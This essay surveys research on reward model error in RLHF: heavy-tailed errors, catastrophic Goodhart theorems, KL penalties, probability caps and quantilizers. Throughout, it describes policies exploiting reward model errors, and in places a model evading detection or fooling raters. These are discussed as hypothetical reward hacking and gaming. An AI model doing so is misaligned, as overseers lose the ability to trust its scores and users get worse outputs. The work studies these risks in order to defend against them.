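# Rare and adversarial inputs as a source of heavy-tailed reward model error

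## Reward models, their errors, and light and heavy tails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements on pairs of responses, fit a second neural network, called the reward model, to those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates human approval, and this estimate is sometimes badly wrong. A reward model can score ordinary responses sensibly and still give a very high score to a repeated word or a string of gibberish that the language model almost never writes. Whether such strings matter for predicting the result of training is an open question, and the answer depends largely on whether the reward model's error is light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

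### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

The process starts from a language model that already follows instructions, called the base policy, π0. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the actions are the next tokens (words or pieces of words), so the policy also assigns a probability to every complete response. Developers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better.

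Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard way to turn these choices into a score. Developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the last token into one number, r. They assume that a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and they train the network to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. Under this assumption, a person is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with the same score, and prefers a response that scores two points higher about 88% of the time.

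This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change its result, and the formula puts no upper limit on the scores. The training data constrain the scores only through the pairs that people compared. In the standard setup, described in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), those pairs are sampled from the base policy. For text very unlike those samples, the score depends on how the network extrapolates.

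In the reinforcement learning stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. A policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, which is the reason *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives for adding a penalty. Lambert lists what the failure looks like in practice: repeated text, sudden changes of language, a glut of special characters, or mathematical reasoning that one can follow to an extremely wrong answer. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 guard against it by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the base policy:

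KL(π‖π0) = average, over responses y that π writes, of ln π(y) − ln π0(y)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The average is taken over the trained policy's responses, so a rare departure from the base policy adds little. Suppose π0 produces some response one time in a million. If π produces it one time in a thousand, that response contributes 0.001 × ln 1000, or about 0.007 nats. If π always produces it, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats.

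Write U for the reward model's score. Training then aims at the policy that maximizes

average of U under π − β · KL(π‖π0)

where β sets the weight of the penalty, so that a smaller β means harder optimization for reward. Developers often adjust β as training goes on, to hold the divergence near a chosen target. The hope is that a policy close to π0 stays among the kinds of text on which the reward model learned its scores, where its errors should be small.

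This objective has an exact solution. Let Z be the sum, over all responses y, of π0(y) · exp(U(y)/β), and define

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z

Lambert's derivation rearranges the objective into β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. This policy multiplies each response's base probability by exp(U/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response scores ten points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, when β = 1, and by a factor of about 485 million when β = 0.5.

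### Light and heavy tails

The score U is a proxy for the true utility V, the value the designers wanted the response to have, which nobody can measure directly. The error X is the difference between the two, so U = V + X. If a page of gibberish has a true utility of −2 and gets a score of 6, its error is 8.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make the same distinction for measures in general, such as citation counts or a classifier's accuracy on its training data. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that the severity of this effect depends on the tail of the error. They examine the correlation between the measure and the goal among the options that score highest on the measure. When the goal and an independent error both follow normal distributions, this correlation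 fades extremely slowly as the selection becomes stricter. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative.

The tail of a random quantity X is the probability that X exceeds a high level x, as a function of x. X is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than every decaying exponential, meaning that e^(ax) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every a > 0. Otherwise X is light-tailed.

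Light and heavy tails differ greatly at high values. A standard normal variable, which has light tails, exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000 draws and exceeds 5 about three times in ten million, so fewer than one in a hundred of its draws above 4 also exceed 5. A power-law variable that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (for x of at least 1) has a heavy tail, although its standard deviation is 0.87, slightly below the normal variable's. About half of its draws above 4 also exceed 5. It exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws, while the normal variable does so with a probability of about 10^(−23).

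Power laws are one of several kinds of heavy tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies tails by an exponent θ, where the probability of exceeding x falls roughly like exp(−x^θ). A normal variable has θ = 2, an exponential variable has θ = 1, and any tail with θ below 1 is heavy.

The exponential distribution is the boundary between light and heavy tails because the optimal policy contains the factor exp(U/β). If U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, the weights exp(U/β) grow faster than the probabilities shrink, whatever the value of β. The sum Z is then infinite, and no policy is optimal because some other policy always does better on the objective.

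### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what this means for true utility. Their first theorem concerns any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target M and any tolerance ε, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. The proof is a construction. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c. Scale up the probability of everything above t, all by the same factor, until the total is c/t, and scale down the rest to make room. The mean rises by at least about c, since a share c/t of the probability has moved to values above t. The divergence is at most about

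(c/t) · (−ln P(X > t))

and for a heavy tail −ln P(X > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t. As t goes to infinity, the divergence therefore goes to zero, while c can be as large as one likes.

For the 1/x³ law with c = 10 and t = 1,000, the construction raises the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. This increases the average reward by about 15, at a divergence of about 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the average increases by the same amount, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. For a standard normal reward, putting 1% of the probability above 1,000 would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats, and that divergence keeps growing with the threshold.

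A second step extends the result from distributions of numbers to language models. A language model builds its response by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over texts there is a policy that produces it. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on its reward. This adds no divergence beyond that of the construction for numbers.

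A companion theorem shows that if true utility V is light-tailed under the base policy, then a policy's average V approaches the base policy's as the KL divergence between them goes to zero. Together, the two theorems imply that some policies' proxy reward can rise without limit, with almost no KL divergence, while their true utility is no better than before training, which is called catastrophic Goodhart. Such a policy would also be hard to detect from its output. In the example with t at a million, it departs from the base policy once in 100,000 responses, so a reader who checked a thousand responses would have about a 1% chance of seeing anything odd.

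None of this requires an assumption about how error and utility relate. The reassuring half of the paper does. If X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true utility of the optimal policy grows without bound as β goes to zero. Independence enters through the exponential. The weight exp((V + X)/β) splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so optimization pushes up utility exactly as it would if there were no error at all. With V normal with variance 1 and X normal with variance 4, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 has an average utility of 10 and an average error of 40. Most of the gain in score is spurious, but the utility is real. (Strictly, the tails have to be thinner than exponential, since with an exponential tail Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.)

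Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice, and that the obvious ways to weaken the assumption do not work. They show the second point with a simpler model of optimization, which keeps only outputs with a score U above a threshold and then raises the threshold. Suppose that utility V is standard normal, and that the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, yet high scores come almost entirely from outputs with V between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting utility as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, the top of that range, because a higher V still helps an output pass the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since utility stalls at a finite level, whereas with independent light-tailed error it would grow without limit. They offer the same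 kind of dependence as the likely explanation for a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that too much optimization against small reward models lowers true performance, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed.

The heavy-tailed result also has limits. It shows that bad policies with high reward and low divergence exist, but other policies may score just as well on the objective. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both go to infinity in training, which might allow utility to rise. The result also depends on the choice of penalty. Zhang and colleagues study Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more than KL does, and prove that a fixed limit on it bounds the reward gain for tails like exp(−x^θ), including heavy ones. In the power-law example, order-2 Rényi divergence rises from about 11.5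 nats at a threshold of 1,000 to 18.4 at a million, while KL divergence falls toward zero.

### The inputs behind a tail

A reward model is a function from text to numbers, so its rewards have a tail only relative to a probability distribution over inputs. The tail describes how often the rewards for inputs drawn from that distribution exceed a given level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explicitly put a probability distribution over the options before they define the correlation between goal and measure. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues uses the distribution of rewards that the base policy's responses would get.

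The choice can change the answer for the same reward model. Suppose a model's scores on coherent text follow a standard normal distribution and its scores on gibberish follow the 1/x³ law. If we sample only gibberish, the scores are heavy-tailed. If we instead sample from a base policy that writes gibberish once in a billion responses, a sample of 16,000 responses would almost certainly contain none, and its histogram would look normal, but the underlying distribution would still be heavy-tailed. The probability of drawing gibberish that scores above 10 is about 10^(−12), roughly a hundred billion times the probability of drawing coherent text that does.

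There are three candidate distributions. The first is uniformly random strings of tokens, nearly all of which are nonsense. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 of these, each 1,024 tokens long. The second is the output of the base policy, for which they used 16,000 shorter sequences from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. They gave these more weight for their theorem because Llama is "a more reasonable base model than a completely random policy". Neither sample gave clear evidence of a heavy tail. The third is the policy's output during training. This starts as samples from π0 but shifts as training rewards some of them, and it can drift towards text unlike anything in the pairs from which the reward model learned.

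The input includes the prompt as well as the response. Zhang and colleagues write that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed "on in-distribution prompts", so their claim covers only familiar kinds of prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them artificially by raising the size of each score to a power as high as 10 while keeping its sign. This stretches the extremes without changing the ranking of responses, so how heavy a tail is depends on the numerical scale of the reward as well as on the inputs.

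Kwa and colleagues note in a footnote that the reward from a model with a finite context window cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, under any distribution, because the model accepts only finitely many inputs and so its reward has a maximum. They therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

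If scores have a ceiling, Z is always finite and an optimal policy always exists. The threshold t can no longer go to infinity, and the KL divergence needed for a given gain depends on how high the scores go. Under the 1/x³ law with no ceiling, a gain of 15 took 0.15 nats. If every score above 20 is clipped to 20, the same construction must put more than half of all responses at the ceiling to gain 10, which takes about 4 nats.

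## The case that every possible input counts

There is a serious argument that a large sample of the base policy's responses is the wrong sample for predicting how a reward model will hold up in training, although checking the highest scores in such a sample is the simplest method. Developers fit the reward model to a narrow set of ordinary responses, which leaves its scores on other text almost unconstrained. Optimization favors high scores, so it tends to select responses that the reward model scores too high, and a sample of ordinary responses will almost never include them. Light tails in the sample are therefore no evidence about the outputs that an optimizer will choose, and a forecast has to allow for the worst error on any input that the reward model accepts.

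This argument combines work by different authors, most of whom were writing about optimization or neural networks in general. The conclusion about tails is an inference from their work. Kwa and colleagues come closest to stating it, but only raise it as a possibility.

### What the preference data leave open

Suppose a bad response appears in the preference data only once, in a comparison with a good response whose true score is 1 higher. Under the standard preference formula, the bad response wins such a comparison about 27% of the time. If it wins, the scores that best fit the data put it infinitely far ahead, because a larger gap always makes the recorded choice more probable. Another 100,000 comparisons among other responses would not change this. A real reward model shares its parameters across all responses and trains for a limited time, so its score for the bad response would be finite,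 but the data would do very little to determine it.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves a general version of this for problems in which a policy takes an action and receives a reward. As comparisons accumulate, the best-fitting reward estimate converges on the true reward, but only in a semi-norm, a measure of distance that can be zero between two different reward functions. Errors that the data never test can therefore remain. The paper constructs cases in which the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, provably fails. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), citing such a result, attributes the failure to the policy that produced the data, since a poor policy's responses may reveal little about a better policy's. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization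 in RLHF* (2024) makes the same point about language models, where preferences on responses that the dataset covers badly can be poorly estimated and a policy that optimizes too hard will follow the bad estimates.

A neural network can generalize from few examples, so thin data do not by themselves imply large errors. The main evidence that such errors exist comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, reviewed this work in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Its best guess was that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit every current machine learning system that solves a non-trivial task. The review's most striking example is the Go program KataGo. FAR AI's researchers trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it beat a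 superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. It still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions.

FAR AI then applied this to alignment methods in which a helper network provides the training signal for a main network, as a reward model does in RLHF. Exploiting the helper is part of the main network's training objective, so the adversary can be a fairly stupid process such as gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. FAR AI also said that reward models for language give erroneously high scores to gibberish even when developers keep retraining them on fresh data. It rated the risk of exploitation in RLHF as high, but called the rating subjective. It also acknowledged that most research on adversarial examples concerns settings very different from alignment.

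### How optimization selects errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, named the general problem Goodhart's Curse. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, defines it as the tendency of an agent that optimizes a proxy U to seek out places where U exceeds the true value V. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because very high values of U are more likely to occur where U is wrong.

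The entry builds on a result in decision analysis called the optimizer's curse. Consider five actions that are each worth 10, with estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, and five actions that are each worth −20, with errors whose standard deviation is 100. All ten estimates are right on average, but someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about 90% of the time. Selection favours the options with the noisiest estimates, and for a reward model these are likely to be texts far from anything in the preference data. The problem grows with the number of options, so with fifty bad actions instead of five, the person would almost always choose a bad one. According to Arbital, the same applies to implicit search, since gradient ascent follows upward errors without listing the alternatives.

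Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) illustrates how sharply optimization can change probabilities. A single draw from a standard normal distribution very rarely exceeds 4, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly does. Optimization can also magnify a small error in the target. Suppose we draw numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and pick the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the pick is usually near 0 or near 1, with about equal chances, and the same is true if we replace 0.499 with 0.501. With a million numbers, the pick is almost always near 1 for 0.499 and near 0 for 0.501. By analogy, a reward error too small to affect a lightly trained policy could decide what a strongly optimized policy writes.

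Selecting for error does not always mean losing true value. According to Arbital, nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse, and Garrabrant supplied a case where the curse does little harm. If two normally distributed quantities are positively correlated and we can observe only one, picking its highest value is still the best way to get a high value of the other. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) studied the conditions using the threshold model of optimization that Kwa and colleagues later adopted. It showed that when error and true value are independent, the outcome depends on the tails of their distributions.

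In their application, every possible input counts, because an AI draws a random document from all strings of 10,000 bits and keeps it only if a human rates it highly as a proposal for alignment research. They conclude that, to the extent that this model is accurate, a large part of alignment is finding an evaluator with light-tailed errors. But they also list ways it is inaccurate. Gradient descent favours some solutions over others, so it is not the same as filtering random strings. For the same amount of optimization, reinforcement learning moves much further from the base policy, in KL divergence, than writing many responses and keeping the best one. Rating errors are also probably not independent of the quality of the proposals.

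### How far a sample can see

The surprisal of an output, or of a set of outputs, is minus the natural logarithm of its probability under the base policy, measured in nats. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a chat model. An event with a probability of 1 in 16,000, or about 9.7 nats, occurs once on average in a sample of that size, but is missing from it about 37% of the time. An event has a 95% chance of appearing only if its probability is at least about 1 in 5,300, which is a surprisal of at most about 8.6 nats.

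Larger samples extend this range slowly. Sixteen million responses reach 16.6 nats, and reaching 50 nats would take about 5 × 10^21 responses. An exploit can fall outside the range without being very strange. If it requires five particular choices in a row, each of which the base policy makes one time in ten, its probability is 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to 11.5 nats. A sample of 16,000 would have about a 15% chance of including it.

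Statisticians often extrapolate beyond a sample by fitting a curve to its highest values. Kwa and colleagues used the Hill estimator, which estimates the exponent of a power law from the largest observations, along with plots that compare the data with normal and exponential distributions. This works if the same process produces both the highest sampled scores and the even higher scores outside the sample. A reward model may break that condition. Its high scores on ordinary responses may reflect clear and relevant writing, while its score on 100 copies of the same word depends on how the network extrapolates. A curve fitted to the first group of scores gives little information about the second.

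It was unclear whether scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, had a heavy tail even on uniformly random strings. The Hill estimator was consistent with a light tail, but a plot of the scores against an exponential distribution had an outlier that could indicate a heavy one.

Kwa and colleagues considered sampling inefficient for probing the extreme tail, so they also ran a gradient-guided search for high-scoring strings, which found only modest rewards. But they count more than 10^2000 possible token sequences, too many for any search to cover, so they could not rule out a reward tail heavy enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart in some situations. Their preferred explanation for the finding of Gao, Schulman and Hilton is dependence between error and utility. In a footnote, they suggest as alternatives that better optimization methods might find heavy-tailed reward in open models,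 or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed error.

### Low average error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) gives the argument a formal basis. It shows that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently low average error in the reward model guarantees low regret even in the worst case, where regret is how much less true reward the resulting policy earns than the best policy would. But for any fixed level of average error, there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret.

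Suppose the outputs of a bad policy have a combined probability below ε in the data, and a reward model gives them the highest true reward while scoring all other outputs correctly. The model's average error, as a share of the reward's range, is below ε, yet the bad policy scores at least as well as any other. Bad policies that the data barely cover are easy to find for language, because a dataset of ordinary responses gives almost no probability to most kinds of bad text.

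The positive half of the result offers little practical protection. An average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/p on an output with probability p. Guaranteeing an error below 1 on a one-in-a-billion output would require an average error below one in a billion, which no ordinary test set could confirm.

Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist when the policy pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy, as it does in RLHF. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose that the base policy gives a bad response probability p, that the bad response has a true utility of −5, and that every other response has a true utility and a score of 0. For the optimal policy to write the bad response with probability s, the reward model must give it a score of

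c = β · [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(s/(1 − s))]

With β = 1 and p at one in a billion, a score of about 25.3 makes the optimal policy write the bad response 99% of the time, yet the average error under the base policy is only about 3 × 10^(−8). If p is one in a billion billion, the required score rises to about 46, but the average error falls to about 5 × 10^(−17). The required score grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the error's weight in the average shrinks in proportion to p. So for any β and any limit on average error, the optimal policy can write a sufficiently rare bad response almost every time, if the reward model can score it high enough.

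The theoretical papers differ on that last condition. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) considers a response whose learned reward grows without limit and notes that the optimal RLHF policy would eventually give it all the probability. The paper calls this "rather unrealistic", since a network would have to output an unbounded value. It then assumes a ceiling on the learned reward and shows that RLHF can perform well even when the data cover only part of the space of responses. However, the calculation above requires a score of only about 25, not an unbounded one.

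Another approach changes how the policy uses the reward model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* recommends pessimism, which means optimizing a low estimate of the reward that accounts for uncertainty. The bad response that won its only comparison would then get a low score, because a single comparison is weak evidence. The paper suggests that a regularization term in policy training, like the one used in RLHF, can serve as a form of pessimism. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) drops the regularization and makes the reward model itself pessimistic. Its theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the reward model can represent the true reward. If the dataset also covers some good policy well, the resulting policy will be good too, and the paper concludes that reward hacking will not happen.

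Arbital raises an objection about AIs that are uncertain about human values, and it also applies here. Caution helps only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the proxy is wrong, and a wide search will tend to find places where the uncertainty estimate is also wrong. The theorem on pessimistic reward models avoids this problem by assuming that the true reward lies within the model class. For a neural network trained on human judgements, nobody can check that assumption on every input.

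### From possible errors to probable outputs

This evidence supports the claim that a reward model may have very large errors that no sample of ordinary responses would show, but it doesn't establish how much probability a trained policy will give to the inputs where those errors occur. The result of Fluri and colleagues concerns the worst reward model that a given average error allows, whereas developers have one particular network produced by gradient descent. The Go results suggest that real networks have serious flaws. But the adversary in those experiments could play any legal move and, as far as FAR AI's account goes, was not penalized for straying from ordinary play. A language model in RLHF starts from ordinary text and is penalized for each departure from it.

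FAR AI itself says that high scores for gibberish make a KL penalty necessary, which implies that such errors can exist while the penalty keeps them out of the policy's output. In the calculation above, a score of 15 instead of 25.3 would still be a huge error, but the optimal policy would write the bad response only about 0.3% of the time. Garrabrant's example has no such penalty, because someone picks the largest of a million draws no matter how unusual it is.

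The claim that nothing determines the reward model's values away from its training data also depends on the data staying the same. Developers often collect new comparisons during training, and FAR AI accepts that these may correct the reward model's errors. But it worries that the policy may exploit an error faster than people can correct it, or may learn to fool the people too.

The suggestion that better search might reveal heavy tails has a related gap. Search can find a string with a very high score, such as 50, but one such string is weak evidence of a heavy tail if the base policy would essentially never write anything that scores so high.

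A light-tailed sample is still some evidence. If none of 16,000 responses scores above some threshold, we can be 95% confident that the base policy exceeds that threshold less than about once in 5,300 responses. But this bound gives limited reassurance when β is small. A hidden group of responses with a combined probability of 1 in 5,300 would make up half of what the optimal policy writes if it outscored everything else by only about 8.6 points at β = 1, or by less than one point at β = 0.1.

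## The case that only reachable outputs count

A reward model's error on a string of gibberish does damage only if some policy writes it. On the opposing view, a forecast of what training will produce should count only the outputs that the policy can reach, and the worst error over all possible inputs is of little use. An output can be reachable in two senses. It is reachable within the KL budget if the policy can write it often without using more KL divergence than its training allows. It is reachable by sampling if the policy writes it during training, which gives the algorithm a high score to reinforce.

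An output can be reachable in one sense but not the other. Suppose the base policy writes some exploit once in a billion responses. A policy that writes it 10% of the time can have a KL divergence of only about 1.7 nats from the base policy, so a modest KL budget could allow it. But a training run that draws ten million responses from a policy still close to the base policy has about a 1% chance of drawing the exploit at least once.

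Few texts set out this view in full. The catastrophic Goodhart theorems use the budget meaning of "reachable" but include no argument for it as a general rule, and the sampling meaning appears mostly in online discussion of those theorems.

### What the budget can pay for

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), a forum post with an earlier version of the theorems, explicitly requires an error that is heavy-tailed "under π0". The probability that the base policy scores above x is the total probability of the texts that score above x. A text with probability q adds at most q to this total, however high its score.

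The best string from Kwa and colleagues' gradient-guided search shows how small q can be, with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. The reward model scored it at 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own responses. A policy that wrote the string 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like the chat model, would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model. Kwa and colleagues report that its average score would rise by 0.026, although the two scores they give imply 0.019. If the chat model's scores were normally distributed, keeping only its best responses at the same KL divergence would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations.

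Such a string also leaves the tail almost unchanged. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the chance that an ordinary response scores above x is larger than e^(−1,340) for every x up to about 52, so the string would thicken the tail noticeably only if it scored higher than that. A high enough score can still outweigh a low probability, and β determines how high it must be.

Kwa and colleagues think that if developers hold the divergence near a fixed target, true utility would probably stay near the base policy's level when the error is heavy-tailed. They argue from a toy model in which an AI can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme its exploits are. More extreme exploits increase the divergence, so to stay near the target the policy must either exploit less often or let its ordinary responses get worse. Once the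 average reward is already large, worse responses reduce it only a little, while fewer exploits reduce it a lot, so the policy would lower quality first. By this informal argument, exploits can displace the improvements that the divergence limit was meant to allow, even when the policy stays within that limit.

Kwa and colleagues cite Laidlaw and others, who show that a KL penalty on an agent's actions can be ineffective because small changes in its actions can greatly change the states it reaches. This matters little for a chatbot whose reward depends only on the finished text, but when an agent runs commands on a computer, changing one token can delete a folder instead of listing its contents. Laidlaw and others propose penalizing changes in the states the agent visits. Kwa and colleagues reply that a KL penalty on states would have the same weakness under heavy-tailed error.

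### Capping the probability ratio

KL divergence is an average, so it allows a policy to make a rare output vastly more likely as long as the output stays uncommon. A stricter rule limits each output separately. Suppose that no response may become more than k times likelier than it was under the base policy, so that π(y) ≤ k · π0(y) for every response y. Then for any error X that is never negative,

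average of X under π = Σ π(y) · X(y) ≤ k · Σ π0(y) · X(y) = k · (average of X under π0)

The expected error grows at most k-fold. If some errors are negative, the same bound holds for the positive part of the error. The proof needs no assumption about tails or about how error and utility relate.

The idea is close to quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor developed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy reward and picks at random from the top 1/k, weighted by their base probabilities. Each output in that top share becomes k times more likely, and the rest are never picked. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a quantilizer cannot lose too much utility compared with the base policy, even if an adversary chooses where the errors are. The inequality above shows why. An adversary can place a huge error on a rare output without raising the average error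 much, but the quantilizer makes that output at most k times more likely.

Suppose the base policy writes one exploit once in a million responses, the reward model's error on that exploit is 1,000, and its error on every other response is zero. The base policy's average error is then 0.001. With k = 100, the trained policy writes the exploit at most once in 10,000 responses, so its average error is at most 0.1. The cap also keeps the KL divergence below ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. But a policy with a KL limit of 4.6 nats and no cap could write the exploit 38% of the time, for an average error of about 380.

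The cap also limits the average error when the error is heavy-tailed. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, its average under the base policy is 1.5, so a cap of 100 keeps the average after training below 150. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would have an average error of only about 7, even if it ranked responses by error alone. With a KL budget instead of a cap, the average error could be arbitrarily large. The cap also restores the guarantee that Fluri and colleagues found missing under a KL penalty. If the average error on the base policy's responses is ε, a cap of k keeps it at or below kε after training.

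Choosing the highest-scoring of n responses is subject to the same cap with k = n, because n draws from the base policy include a given response with probability at most n · π0(y). If a reward model's exploits have a combined base probability of one in a hundred million, choosing the best of 10,000 responses returns an exploit with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on how much it can raise a response's probability.

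Bounding the reward, another remedy the post suggests, also caps how much likelier a response can become. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty makes no response more than exp(2/β) times likelier than under the reference policy. This factor is about 7 at β = 1 but about 485 million at β = 0.1, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

The rule has other limits. The post describes a cap on each action, which for a language model is one token. A cap of 1.1 on each token would still let a 500-token response become up to 5 × 10^20 times likelier, so a useful cap has to apply to whole responses. The cap also limits good responses as much as bad ones. With k = 100, a correct proof that the base policy finds once in a million attempts would appear at most once in 10,000. The guarantee is also only relative to the base policy. This is reassuring if the base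 policy is a well-behaved chat model, but much less so if it is a system that searches among random plans, because nobody may know whether even the top fraction of those plans is mostly safe. Most RLHF implementations use a KL penalty and no cap, so the guarantee does not explain why current training works as well as it does.

### What training has to sample

A training algorithm still has to find the bad policies that the theorems describe, and in RLHF it learns from responses that the policy itself wrote. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argued in the comments that, to learn a policy that occasionally earns an enormous reward, the model would probably have to produce some of those extreme responses during training, where developers could see them. The responses might be too rare to find by reading a sample, but if they score high enough to change the policy drastically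 despite their rarity, they should stand out as outliers.

The examples of catastrophic Goodhart support this. In one, the policy raises the probability of rewards above 1,000 to one in a hundred, under a 1/x³ law. A log of 10,000 training responses would then contain about 100 scores above 1,000, whereas the highest of 10,000 scores from the base policy would typically be around 20. In the version with a threshold of a million, someone reading a sample of responses would almost never see one that scored above the threshold. But the training software scores every response, and a log of ten million would contain about 100 scores above a million.

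Kwa accepted the criticism. The post had claimed that it would be impossible to tell from the policy's actions whether it was exploiting the reward, and he changed "impossible" to "difficult". He was still concerned that future forms of reinforcement learning might optimize so well that a model pursues high reward even in situations that never came up in training, and that they might be opaque, so developers could not look for outliers. He suggested that an agent might reinforce itself internally by simulating situations it could be in, without producing a full sequence of actions that anyone could inspect. He added that he had no particular sense that the field was heading this way.

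The reader had already allowed for one exception, which they called "much more specific and speculative". A model might come to aim at whatever its reward signal is, work out the reward function, and produce an extreme response for the first time after training.

The outlier check works best against extremely high scores and is much weaker against bad responses that score only slightly above good ones. When β is small, a one-point advantage can be enough to make such responses common, and a score one point above the usual range would not look unusual in a log. The check could therefore prevent catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense and still miss the milder errors that Kwa and colleagues suspect caused the result of Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

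It also requires developers to act on what they see. In the same discussion, Kwa wrote that most things work only because people notice when a metric stops tracking what they care about and then fix the metric. He thought that a reward model as capable as the policy and continually updated on new data might have errors smaller than the differences in true utility. He opposed training AIs to maximize a fixed reward function with heavy-tailed error.

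### Whether a trained policy searches for high scores

The case for counting every input often treats the policy as searching all possible outputs for the one with the highest score. Some alignment researchers argue that this describes one particular design, an agent that aims to propose whatever plan its evaluator will rate highest. They expect this design to fail because the agent will look for the evaluator's mistakes, and they doubt that anyone can build an evaluator it could not fool. But training a network with a reward signal need not produce such an agent. When a response scores well, the update strengthens the computations that produced it, which does not require the network to model the evaluator or aim at high scores. A network that earned its rewards by writing clear answers may have acquired only a tendency to write clear answers, which would not lead it to try gibberish.

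The optimizer's curse is also weaker when a system compares few options. If someone has noisy estimates of three equally good plans, with normally distributed errors, and picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. With a million plans, the average overestimate is about 4.9 standard deviations. People usually compare a few plans, and a trained network may do the same.

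The argument concerns only what a trained agent aims at when it makes decisions. Its proponents explicitly set aside what happens when a reward model grades an agent's behaviour during training, and they do not claim that training never reinforces an exploit.

Critics reply that a system can be unsafe even if it considers only a few plans, because the reward model's errors may have shaped which plans it proposes. For example, if the reward model overrates confident wrong answers, training may give the policy a tendency to write them without any search. Critics also doubt that a policy with limited exploration would learn the intended task instead of the reward, unless the two match on the responses it explores. Proponents answer that a slightly wrong tendency is less dangerous than a search for errors, because the policy has no incentive to widen the gap between its behaviour and the designers'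 wishes. Critics think a slightly wrong goal can be just as harmful if a capable system pursues it hard enough.

One of these critics also argues that an evaluator only has to be right about the inputs that the agent could find and exploit, which supports the reachable view.

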